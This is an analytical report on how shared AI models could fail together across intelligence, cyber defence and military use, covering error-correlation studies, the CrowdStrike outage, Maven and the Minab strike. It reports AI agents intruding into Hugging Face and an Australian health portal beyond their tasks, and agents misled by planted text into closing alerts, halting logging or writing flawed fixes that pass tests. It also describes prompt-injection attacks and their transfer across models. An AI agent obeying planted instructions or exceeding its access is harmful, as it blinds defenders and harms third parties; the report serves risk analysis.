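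This dispute matters less to someone planning a backup than to a statistician. If the main model and the backup both fail on the same input, the organisation has no answer, whatever the reason. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy. Using a different supplier may help if two developers share a bad habit, but not if every current model fails on the problem.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%, so checking models two at a time can understate how often they all fail. No method of voting or choosing among the models can help with those 17 problems, because no model gave the right answer. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3.0% and 8.1%, and a few faulty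 answer keys would change the estimate. The paper is also a preprint by a single author, and mathematics problems are very different from the work of a power company or a defence ministry.

Some pairs of models are less likely to fail together than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models using file compression. Two models' answers have patterns in common if a compression program saves a lot of space by storing them together. The researchers then checked whether models with similar patterns also shared mistakes on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where zero means no more agreement than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. The link was modest for any given pair, but it ran in the same direction on all ten tests. The more usual approach, comparing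 what the answers meant, barely distinguished the pairs. Even the most different models failed together more often than expected by chance.

Forecasting gives a sense of how little an extra model may add. A standard formula converts n correlated forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between agents on different models the correlation was about 0.40, and ten were worth 2.2. A simulated market of ten agents on one model got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% that a single agent managed alone.

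*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 real-world forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models Spiro tested are also now old. He found no sign that their shared errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus, but his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

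Better models may not keep becoming more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that AI-written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, particularly extreme ones such as the largest permitted number. But the stronger models differed more from each other in how they failed than the weaker ones did, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues saw on multiple-choice questions. The answer may depend on the task, so an organisation can't rely on someone else's benchmark to judge whether its backup would fail in the same way as its main system.

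### Does one attack work on many models?

An attacker would want to know whether a hidden instruction that works on one model will work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that investigated this, run with help from several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to do something harmful and hide it from the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

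How well an attack carried over to other models depended heavily on which model it had already worked against. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) similarly found that attacks developed automatically on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5.

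Practising on a free model therefore seems to help an attacker little against the best systems, but an attack that beats the best system may work on almost all the others. The second conclusion rests on only 44 attacks against Claude Opus 4.5. Participants could also see the whole conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually can't. They could adapt a trick that had worked on one model for use on another, which probably made attacks look more transferable than they are. The 13 models date from 2025, so newer ones may differ.

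### What happened when CrowdStrike's update failed

The best-measured case of one fault stopping many organisations is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent on 19 July 2024 to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. No AI model or attacker was involved. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update required 21 pieces of input but the program supplied only 20. Falcon crashed when it tried to read the missing one, and because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

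CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Withdrawing the update did not fix machines that had already crashed, so technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike's chief executive said on 25 July that more than 97% of the affected Windows installations were running again.

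The faulty file was for Windows, so Macs and Linux computers were not affected. Some customers had set Falcon to run an older, better-tested version of the program, but this did not protect them. The setting did not apply to the smaller, frequently issued files that defined what the program looked for, and the fault was in one of those. Organisations running different versions of Falcon could therefore still be hit by the same fault.

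A faulty AI model could be easier to recover from if it runs in the developer's data centre, because the developer can restore the previous version for every customer without anyone having to repair the customers' own machines. But the fault could take much longer to notice, because a model can give subtly worse advice without crashing.

There appears to be no publicly known case of one AI flaw disabling several national-security bodies at once. The Amazon, LiteLLM, Microsoft and Hugging Face incidents are not known to have done so. Governments would have good reason to keep such a failure secret, so the lack of a public case offers limited reassurance. The claim that such a failure could happen is based on the shared components, the tests of correlated error and the CrowdStrike precedent.

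### What limits the spread

Organisations that use the same model usually give it different instructions, documents and tools, so an attack that works in one set-up may fail in another. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the techniques that worked best against coding agents mostly differed from those that worked best against agents handling other tasks. But different set-ups give uneven protection, since one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The protection is also weaker when a vendor sells hundreds of customers the same standard set-up and few change it.

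Because access controls limit what a misled agent can do, the same flaw may be serious in one organisation and trivial in another. If agents also need approval before they send anything outside the organisation, an instruction that copies itself is less likely to spread to other organisations.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies can run a separate copy of a model on a classified network with no connection to the internet. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it had set up OpenAI's GPT-4 in this way for American intelligence agencies. An outage at the developer's public service would not stop such a copy, and a bad update would reach it only when staff chose to install it. But copying a model also copies any backdoor in its weights. Analysts also often want the model so that it can read foreign documents, and those documents can carry hidden instructions onto the isolated network. Repairs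 arrive more slowly too, so an isolated copy may keep a flaw for weeks after the public version has been fixed.

When a developer fixes a model that it hosts itself, every customer gets the fix at once, including those who never knew about the flaw. A faulty update reaches them just as quickly. A developer can reduce that danger by sending an update to a small share of customers first and watching for trouble, as CrowdStrike began doing with its detection files after July 2024. But when the update fixes an urgent security flaw, the remaining customers stay open to attack while the developer checks that the fix is safe.

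## What would fail in intelligence, cyber defence and military operations?

The harm that a flaw in a shared model could do depends on what the model is used for. American officials speak openly about Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for military operations, and the CIA has described some of its plans for AI. Governments disclose much less about AI in cyber defence, and a lot of the public evidence there comes from companies that sell the technology.

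### Intelligence: one error that looks like three sources

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and now plans to put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software to draft key judgements, edit text, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and flag trends. The projects include data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Ellis promised that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

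Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report that no human helped to write, while Defense One reports only that AI generated it. The CIA does not appear to have disclosed what the report was about, which model wrote it or who checked it, so it could have been anything from a routine digest to an assessment that someone acted on. Intelligence agencies' wider use of AI is better established. Semafor notes that the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, were both using it in 2024.

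A small translation error could mislead several governments. In a hypothetical case, American, British and Australian analysts use translation tools that run on the same model. A foreign army they all watch adopts a new abbreviation for "exercise", and the model mistakes it for an older one meaning "mobilisation". Each agency intercepts different messages by its own means, but all three tools translate a notice about an exercise as one about a mobilisation, in fluent English with no sign that the translation is uncertain.

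When the analysts compare notes, they seem to have three separate sources that agree. Intelligence agencies already watch for circular reporting, in which one source arrives by several routes and looks like several. They guard against it by tracing each report to its origin, but that would not help here because the intercepts really are separate. The agencies share only the translation model, which a list of sources may not mention.

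An example gives a sense of how far this could mislead the analysts. Suppose they initially think a mobilisation is 5% likely, and each agency's reporting would point to a mobilisation 80% of the time if one were under way and 10% of the time if not. One such report multiplies the odds of a mobilisation by 8 (0.80 ÷ 0.10), and three independent reports multiply them by 8³, or 512.

| Evidence | Chance of a mobilisation |
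|---|---|
| No reports | 5% |
| One report | 30% |
| Three independent reports | 96% |
| Three reports that share a fifth of their false-alarm risk | 57% |
| Three reports that are always right or wrong together | 30% |

The 57% figure assumes that two of the ten percentage points of false-alarm risk come from a fault in the model that affects all three agencies at once. That fault raises the chance of three false reports at the same time from one in 1,000 to about one in 50. Analysts who didn't know about it would tell their ministers that a mobilisation was almost certain when the evidence supported little more than an even chance. If the ministers then put forces on alert, the foreign army would see real military preparations in response to its exercise.

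A hostile intelligence service could try to cause such an error on purpose. If the agencies' tools run on a model that anyone can buy, the service could test messages on the commercial version, keep the ones the model misreads, and send them over channels it expects the agencies to monitor. It would have to guess which version the agencies run and what instructions they give the model.

A linguist who read the original messages would probably catch the error, and satellite images of full barracks might cast doubt on it. Using different models would help somewhat, though Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Ellis wants the CIA to buy from several vendors so that no single company can constrain its work. That policy would not prevent this error if every agency picked the same model for translation.

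*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that analysts must constantly judge both how an agency produced its intelligence and whether the information is reliable. For machine-translated material, they could do this only if each report recorded which model and version was used for the translation.

### Cyber defence: an intrusion that raises no alarm

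Security software has used AI to search logs for unusual activity since the 1990s, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Newer models also find flaws in code, write fixes and analyse attackers' behaviour. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, whereas a year earlier models were finding fewer than 100. The total was provisional because contractors were still checking the reports. Anthropic also formed a consortium, Project Glasswing, to help secure critical software against AI-driven attacks.

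In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that would coordinate scanning for software flaws and prioritise repairs, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). Finding flaws is the best-documented use of AI in cyber defence. There is much less public evidence on how far governments let AI sort urgent alerts from harmless ones or install fixes without a person's approval.

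A tool that triages alerts needs to read records from nearly every computer in an organisation. If it also responds to attacks, it needs permission to disconnect machines, lock accounts or change code. An intruder who takes over one employee's account can reach only what that employee can, but someone who misleads the security tool may gain influence over the whole network, and the tool's actions will look like routine defence. Tools that search for flaws also attract attackers, because their lists of unrepaired flaws show how to break in. A national clearinghouse could hold a very long list of these flaws.

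Suppose a ministry's AI agent reviews 10,000 alerts a day, closes 9,900 as harmless and passes 100 to human investigators. An intruder tries to log in and, in place of a user name, enters a sentence claiming that certain internet addresses belong to an approved security test. The login fails, but the system records the sentence in its log. The agent reads the log, treats the claim as true and closes every later alert involving those addresses. The intruder then spends two weeks copying email with a stolen password. The investigators still receive about 100 alerts a day and notice nothing unusual. Adrien Merveille gives a second-hand account of much the same trick, in which an agent stopped logging attackers' activity.

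The agent could also get the repair wrong. Suppose the ministry later finds the software flaw that exposed the password and asks the agent to fix it. If the intruder has left a misleading comment in the code, the agent might write a fix that passes the ministry's automated tests but still leaves a way in. The ministry would mark the flaw as repaired and stop checking for it.

Random spot checks are a weak defence against something this rare. Suppose the intrusion sets off 20 alerts in total and the agent closes them all. If investigators re-examine a random 1% of closed alerts, their chance of seeing at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to re-examine about 14% of closed alerts, or nearly 1,400 a day. They would also have to recognise the alert as suspicious when they saw it.

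More selective checks would work better. Investigators could look at any large group of alerts that the agent closed for the same reason, and they would learn by calling the testing team that nobody had approved a test. An older detection program with fixed rules can also send its alerts straight to people. It doesn't follow instructions in the text it scans, but it misses attacks that fit none of its rules.

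### What Maven does, and who uses it

The US government owns the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir develops. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other data into a single picture for commanders. It grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that it is used by all the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations.

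Maven is now used for much more than choosing targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He also says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

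In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, with stable funding and long-term management. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported a budget request of more than $1.5 billion to widen access. In August, however, a Pentagon official said only that the department was still weighing its options for command-and-control programmes. Unnamed sources said the Pentagon had disclosed little progress beyond fragmented deployments. Maven's large number of users therefore doesn't show that every headquarters depends on it in the same way.

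The campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, provides the best evidence of Maven's use in combat. Stanley credits it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less certain. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a narrower role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. *Media Tip Sheet* (George Washington University, 2026)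 attributes the news of Claude's use to two unnamed sources and notes that the Pentagon had not clarified what the model did.

The press also reported that American forces used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the details remain classified. Both reports appeared while the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing limits on the military use of Anthropic's models.

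Official US policy favours rapid adoption. In a January 2026 memorandum from the Department of War (2026), also called the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted vendors' newest models in service within 30 days of public release and AI agents at work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). A board would meet monthly to waive any requirement not set by law that caused delays, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. He also called for systems with replaceable parts, which could make a faulty model easier to remove, but the 30-day target leaves little time to find faults before a model enters service.

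Allies are adopting the same platform. In March, while NATO was still installing its version of Maven, Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes that the alliance's staff were "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached full technical capability on 22 June and had approval to run on the alliance's classified network. A fault in the platform could therefore affect both NATO and American headquarters. NATO's version can work with different AI models, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, so a fault in one model would affect only the headquarters using it.

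### Operations: twelve aircraft that cannot fly

In logistics, a flawed input can cause serious trouble even if no one chooses a wrong target. In a hypothetical example, depots use a code to mark refuelling aircraft that mechanics have repaired but not yet inspected. After an update, the model that summarises the depots' reports starts counting these aircraft as ready. A planning tool then lists 40 available aircraft when only 28 can fly.

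Planners use the total of 40 to schedule a large air operation three days later. A second tool uses the same total to decide where to send inspectors and spare parts, and picks a base that appears worse off. The error therefore delays the inspections that would have made the total correct. On the morning of the operation, crews discover that the plan is 12 aircraft short. The commander can cancel the operation or send the strike aircraft with less fuel in reserve.

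Each tool after the first calculates correctly. A careful officer who compares the readiness summary, flight schedule and spare-parts plan could be reassured that they agree, but they agree because all three start from the same misreading, much as the three intelligence agencies did. Someone who phoned the depot and asked how many aircraft could fly would discover the problem in minutes.

Borrowing aircraft from an ally may not help the commander. If the ally's headquarters uses the same model to read reports with the same code, some of its spare aircraft may not be able to fly either.

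This failure is probably more of a future risk than a present one. Harper quotes Stanley as saying the Pentagon is "not good at" connecting its supply and logistics systems but is working on the problem. At present, many of the steps in the example are connected through people and separate databases, which slows the work but gives someone a chance to notice that a number looks wrong.

### The strike on the school at Minab

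A strike in the Iran campaign shows how wrong information can pass through a fast targeting process. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The building stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed it as a military site.

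The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Satellite images showed that the school had been separated from the base by about 2017. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. Some of them expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

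Accounts differ on the cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target lists over many years, and thought AI comparing old and new images might have caught the change. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said the targeting platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

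Nobody has shown that an AI vulnerability or an attacker contributed to the strike. But a single outdated record passed every stage of review, and a record that an attacker had altered or a model had misread would have gone through the same stages. Such a record might also have been harder to catch, because the Minab record was at least visibly old.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the work, these functions have already caught some anomalies. Staff now have more reason to expect Maven to catch mistakes, so they may check less carefully themselves.

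### How well do people check AI's work?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough question. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields. Computer advice usually improved people's performance overall, but wrong advice led some of them into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. In pooled results from a few comparable medical studies, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure made the bias worse. Training helped in some studies, as did making users accountable for their decisions and presenting information instead of a recommendation.

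Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They gave a first answer, and some then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their minds. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants were also more willing to follow either kind of adviser when the researchers described it as highly competent.

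The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for wrong answers. Trained officers might be more careful, or they might have less time to think. Still, the result suggests that a short introduction to AI, which is likely all that many of Maven's new users have had, could leave people at the point on the curve where they trust AI most.

Even fairly thorough training may not stop people from being misled by faulty AI advice. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients.

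None of these studies measured analysts or targeting staff using today's systems on real work. Together they give good reason to expect that human reviewers will miss some errors, but they don't show how many. Adding more reviewers helps less than it seems if all of them rely on the same display. Three people who each catch 80% of errors independently would together miss less than 1% (0.2³ = 0.008). If all three trust the same wrong database entry, they could miss nearly the 20% that one person working alone would miss.

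Central Command was poorly placed to review targets carefully before the Minab strike. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. No such team reviewed the site, although it's unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared much of the target list earlier and many people worked in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone had to consider each target. Even so, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review".

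### Silent errors, outages and manual alternatives

Staff usually notice an outage within minutes and can decide how to respond. A silent error keeps doing harm until someone notices it, and then staff have to check the many decisions it may have affected. Suppose an AI tool informs 100 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong for 90 days. Its users would have to find 180 bad decisions among 9,000, with nothing to mark them.

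An outage can still be the more dangerous of the two if it comes at the wrong moment. Losing Maven for six hours in peacetime would inconvenience a headquarters, but if the outage comes during a missile attack, the headquarters may not recover in time to respond. An attacker could time the outage to coincide with the missiles.

People could still do the essential work without AI, but far more slowly and on a smaller scale. The table divides military operations into targeting and logistics.

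| Function | If the AI stops | If the AI is silently wrong | Manual alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Unread material piles up | Agencies may appear to confirm one another's error | Analysts and linguists, for the most important material |
| Cyber defence | Alerts go unsorted | An intrusion may look like a quiet week | Fixed-rule detection and human investigators |
| Targeting | Staff approve fewer targets a day | Forces may strike the wrong place | Traditional review by analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers |
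| Logistics and reporting | Headquarters lose their overview of supplies and units | Plans count on equipment that isn't available | Phone calls, radio and spreadsheets, if staff still practise using them |

Maven processes 6 million pages a day. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Nobody read all those pages before Maven existed, so a commander who lost it would probably return to something like the slower campaigns fought before. A force that had planned to strike 340 targets a day would have to choose which ones mattered most.

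The American military's rule for such situations is called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), and it means that units should have three backups for communications and other essential systems. But a backup works only if people know how to use it, and some of the old methods are disappearing. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. In his January memorandum, Hegseth also tells officials to review the funding of military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Switching Maven off for a day during an exercise would be a good test of the manual alternatives, but a commander might worry that doing so would put the exercise's funding at risk.

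## How could an AI vulnerability lead to a crisis between states?

No publicly known flaw in an AI system has caused a crisis between governments, but one plausibly could in four ways. A state that finds a flaw may keep it secret and use it. A government whose AI fails may mistake an accident for an attack, or blame the wrong country. A state that expects to lose its AI in a war may act before that happens. Armed forces may attack the data centers AI runs in, as Iran did in March 2026, though it was already at war.

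### Keeping a flaw for later use

Suppose an American intelligence agency discovers a phrase that makes a popular model reveal the documents it is working on. If foreign ministries use the model, the agency can use the phrase to spy on them. But American hospitals and government agencies use the model too, and another country may find the same phrase. If the agency told the developer, the developer could fix the flaw and protect all the model's users, but the agency could no longer use it to spy.

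The United States decides whether to disclose or keep flaws in ordinary software through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. ("Equity" here means an agency's stake in the outcome.) An agency that learns of a flaw the vendor doesn't know about submits it to a board of officials from across the government. The board weighs how many people use the product and how badly an attack could hurt them against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations. It also considers the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reviews the case each year.

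According to the charter, disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, but outsiders can't check how often the board follows that principle. American intelligence officials reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had first considered in earlier years, but they did not say how many it kept secret.

The charter also fits AI poorly. It excludes the misuse of a product's available features, and a lawyer could argue that prompt injection falls under this exclusion because language models are meant to read text. An agency that took this view could keep a powerful hidden instruction without asking the board.

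Since September 2021, a Chinese rule has required companies that supply software or network equipment in China to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rule also restricts publishing flaws before a fix is ready and bars people from giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Cary and Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares these reports with China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to an increase in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws, though it couldn't see inside the Chinese system.

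The American process covers flaws the government knows about, while the Chinese rule requires companies to report the flaws they know about to the state, often before a fix exists. A Chinese AI developer that found a serious flaw in its own model might therefore have to tell the state before it tells its customers.

The best-known case of a government losing control of a software flaw it had kept secret is EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used for more than five years. An unidentified group published it in April 2017, and the WannaCry attack used it a month later to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, the attack disrupted at least 81 of 236 National Health Service trusts. The British and American governments blamed North Korea, which meant that a method the NSA had kept secret had helped an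 American adversary disrupt an ally's hospitals.

Even so, it did not cause a dispute between Britain and the United States. The danger is probably greater between rivals, because a government that finds a rival's hidden access to its systems during a confrontation may read it as preparation for war. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had had access to some American critical infrastructure for at least five years. That caused alarm and public accusations, but no military response.

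Whether a state should keep a flaw depends partly on how soon someone else will find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 exploitable flaws and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a different set of flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% are independently rediscovered within a year. If those rates held steady, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years would be about 25% on the first estimate (1 − 0.943⁵) and up to 67% on the second (1 − 0.8⁵).

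Both estimates predate AI models that find thousands of software flaws. If several countries have such models, they will probably find the same flaws sooner, which makes it riskier for a state to keep a flaw secret. A developer that hosts its own model can also remove a flaw by accident whenever it releases a new version. These are good reasons to expect states to hoard AI flaws less than Windows flaws, but they are weaker when a state doesn't use the flawed system itself. Chinese agencies would risk little of their own security by keeping quiet about a flaw in an American model they don't run.

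### The cryptography statement of December 2026

A recent case shows a government deciding how much to reveal about a dangerous discovery. The flaws were in the mathematics of encryption rather than in the AI models that found them, which worked as their developers intended. Encryption protects messages, payments and software updates whether or not anyone uses AI.

According to The Paypers (2026), the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement on 2 December 2026 that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies expected criminals and hostile states to gain similar capabilities eventually.

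The NSA's own advisory, published the same day, was more urgent. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes it as calling the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. The NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary and future quantum computers, and to isolate and monitor any equipment they could not fix immediately. The two documents are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but each gives a quite different impression when read alone.

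The companies had told the government, and at least some other firms received a briefing. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," but added that he couldn't yet give all the details (The Standard, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and others jointly urged organisations to change their encryption "as soon as possible".

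The joint statement did not identify the affected cryptography, and the NSA did not name the companies that made the discoveries. The public therefore doesn't know how the methods work, what they would cost to use or which systems are most exposed. It's also unclear whether any foreign government has the details. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, backing a faster but measured transition, but he could have done so without a private briefing.

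Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new way to approach some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the method did not break the standards in practice, and cryptographers who reviewed it agreed. One of them, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University, said an attack would need unrealistic amounts of computing power. This finding may not have been the agencies' main concern. They urged everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which suggests that the withheld discoveries mostly concern older methods, though nobody has confirmed this.

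Publishing the details of an attack before people can defend themselves would help attackers, which is an ordinary reason to withhold them. Foreign governments may still wonder whether the NSA, which breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, can now read more of their messages. It is not publicly known whether the equities board considered the discoveries. The US government urged the whole world to upgrade, which is good evidence that it did not want only to exploit them. But an upgrade protects only future messages. Any state that has stored old ones could still read them if it obtained a working method, so the companies that make such discoveries become attractive targets for spies.

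### An accident, an attack or the wrong culprit

Two navies could be in a stand-off near a disputed island when the AI agent that one country's fuel depots depend on starts sending tankers to the wrong ports. The developer may have released a faulty update. A criminal or the other navy's government may have planted an instruction in an invoice. The agent may also have made a strange decision that nobody asked for. Engineers might run the same request again and find that it works, but this would prove little because the model's answers vary.

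The government has to choose a response before it knows whether it is dealing with an accident or an attack. It may retaliate against a country that did nothing, or it may mistake an attack for an accident and leave the attacker inside the system just before fighting starts.

American officials faced a similar problem in February 1998, when intruders broke into military computers while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators eventually identified the intruders as two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The officials had time to find out who was responsible. If they had wrongly blamed Iraq, they would have been accusing a country they were already considering bombing.

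An AI agent could break into another country's systems without any human intending it. OpenAI learned that its test agents might have broken into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. If those agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have seen a skilled attack from American systems, and Washington would have had no explanation to offer. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. That incident was probably easier to handle because Australia is a close American ally rather than a rival.

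Past behaviour is the best reason to doubt that such confusion would start a conflict. Governments have mostly answered the many serious cyberattacks against them with investigations, sanctions, criminal charges or secret attacks of their own. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Governments also don't rely on computer evidence alone. An informant or an intercepted call may identify an attacker who left no useful digital trace.

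This objection is strong when a government has time to wait. But if an AI tool that helps detect missile launches fails, its users may have only minutes to respond. They would be most likely to suspect an attack when tension was highest. The public record of cyber incidents contains few cases like that, so it is less reassuring about them.

### Acting before the AI is lost

The more an armed force depends on AI, the more it stands to lose if an enemy disables that AI before the force can use it. A general who learns that a rival may have found a flaw in the force's main planning system has a reason to use the system while it still works.

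A simple calculation shows when that reason becomes decisive. Suppose that starting a war now would cost a country 40 units of harm. Waiting costs nothing if the rival holds back, but 100 if the rival disables the country's AI and then attacks. Where q is the chance that the rival does so, waiting has an expected cost of 100q. Acting early looks better when

100q > 40, which means q > 40%.

Now suppose the country has practised working without AI, so that the harm from losing it first would be only 50. Acting early then looks better only if q is above 80%. The numbers are invented, and real leaders don't decide this way, but the comparison shows why a reliable backup could make a country less nervous as well as better prepared. A rival that knows about the backup also has less to gain from attacking first.

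Judging by past wars, leaders seldom attack because they fear being attacked first. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Reiter (1995) examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and judged that only three began mainly because one side feared an imminent attack. Striking first is politically damaging, and leaders usually hope that a crisis will pass. Instead of attacking, a country could stop using the suspect system, switch to another model or put its forces on alert. An alert may frighten the other side, but it can be reversed.

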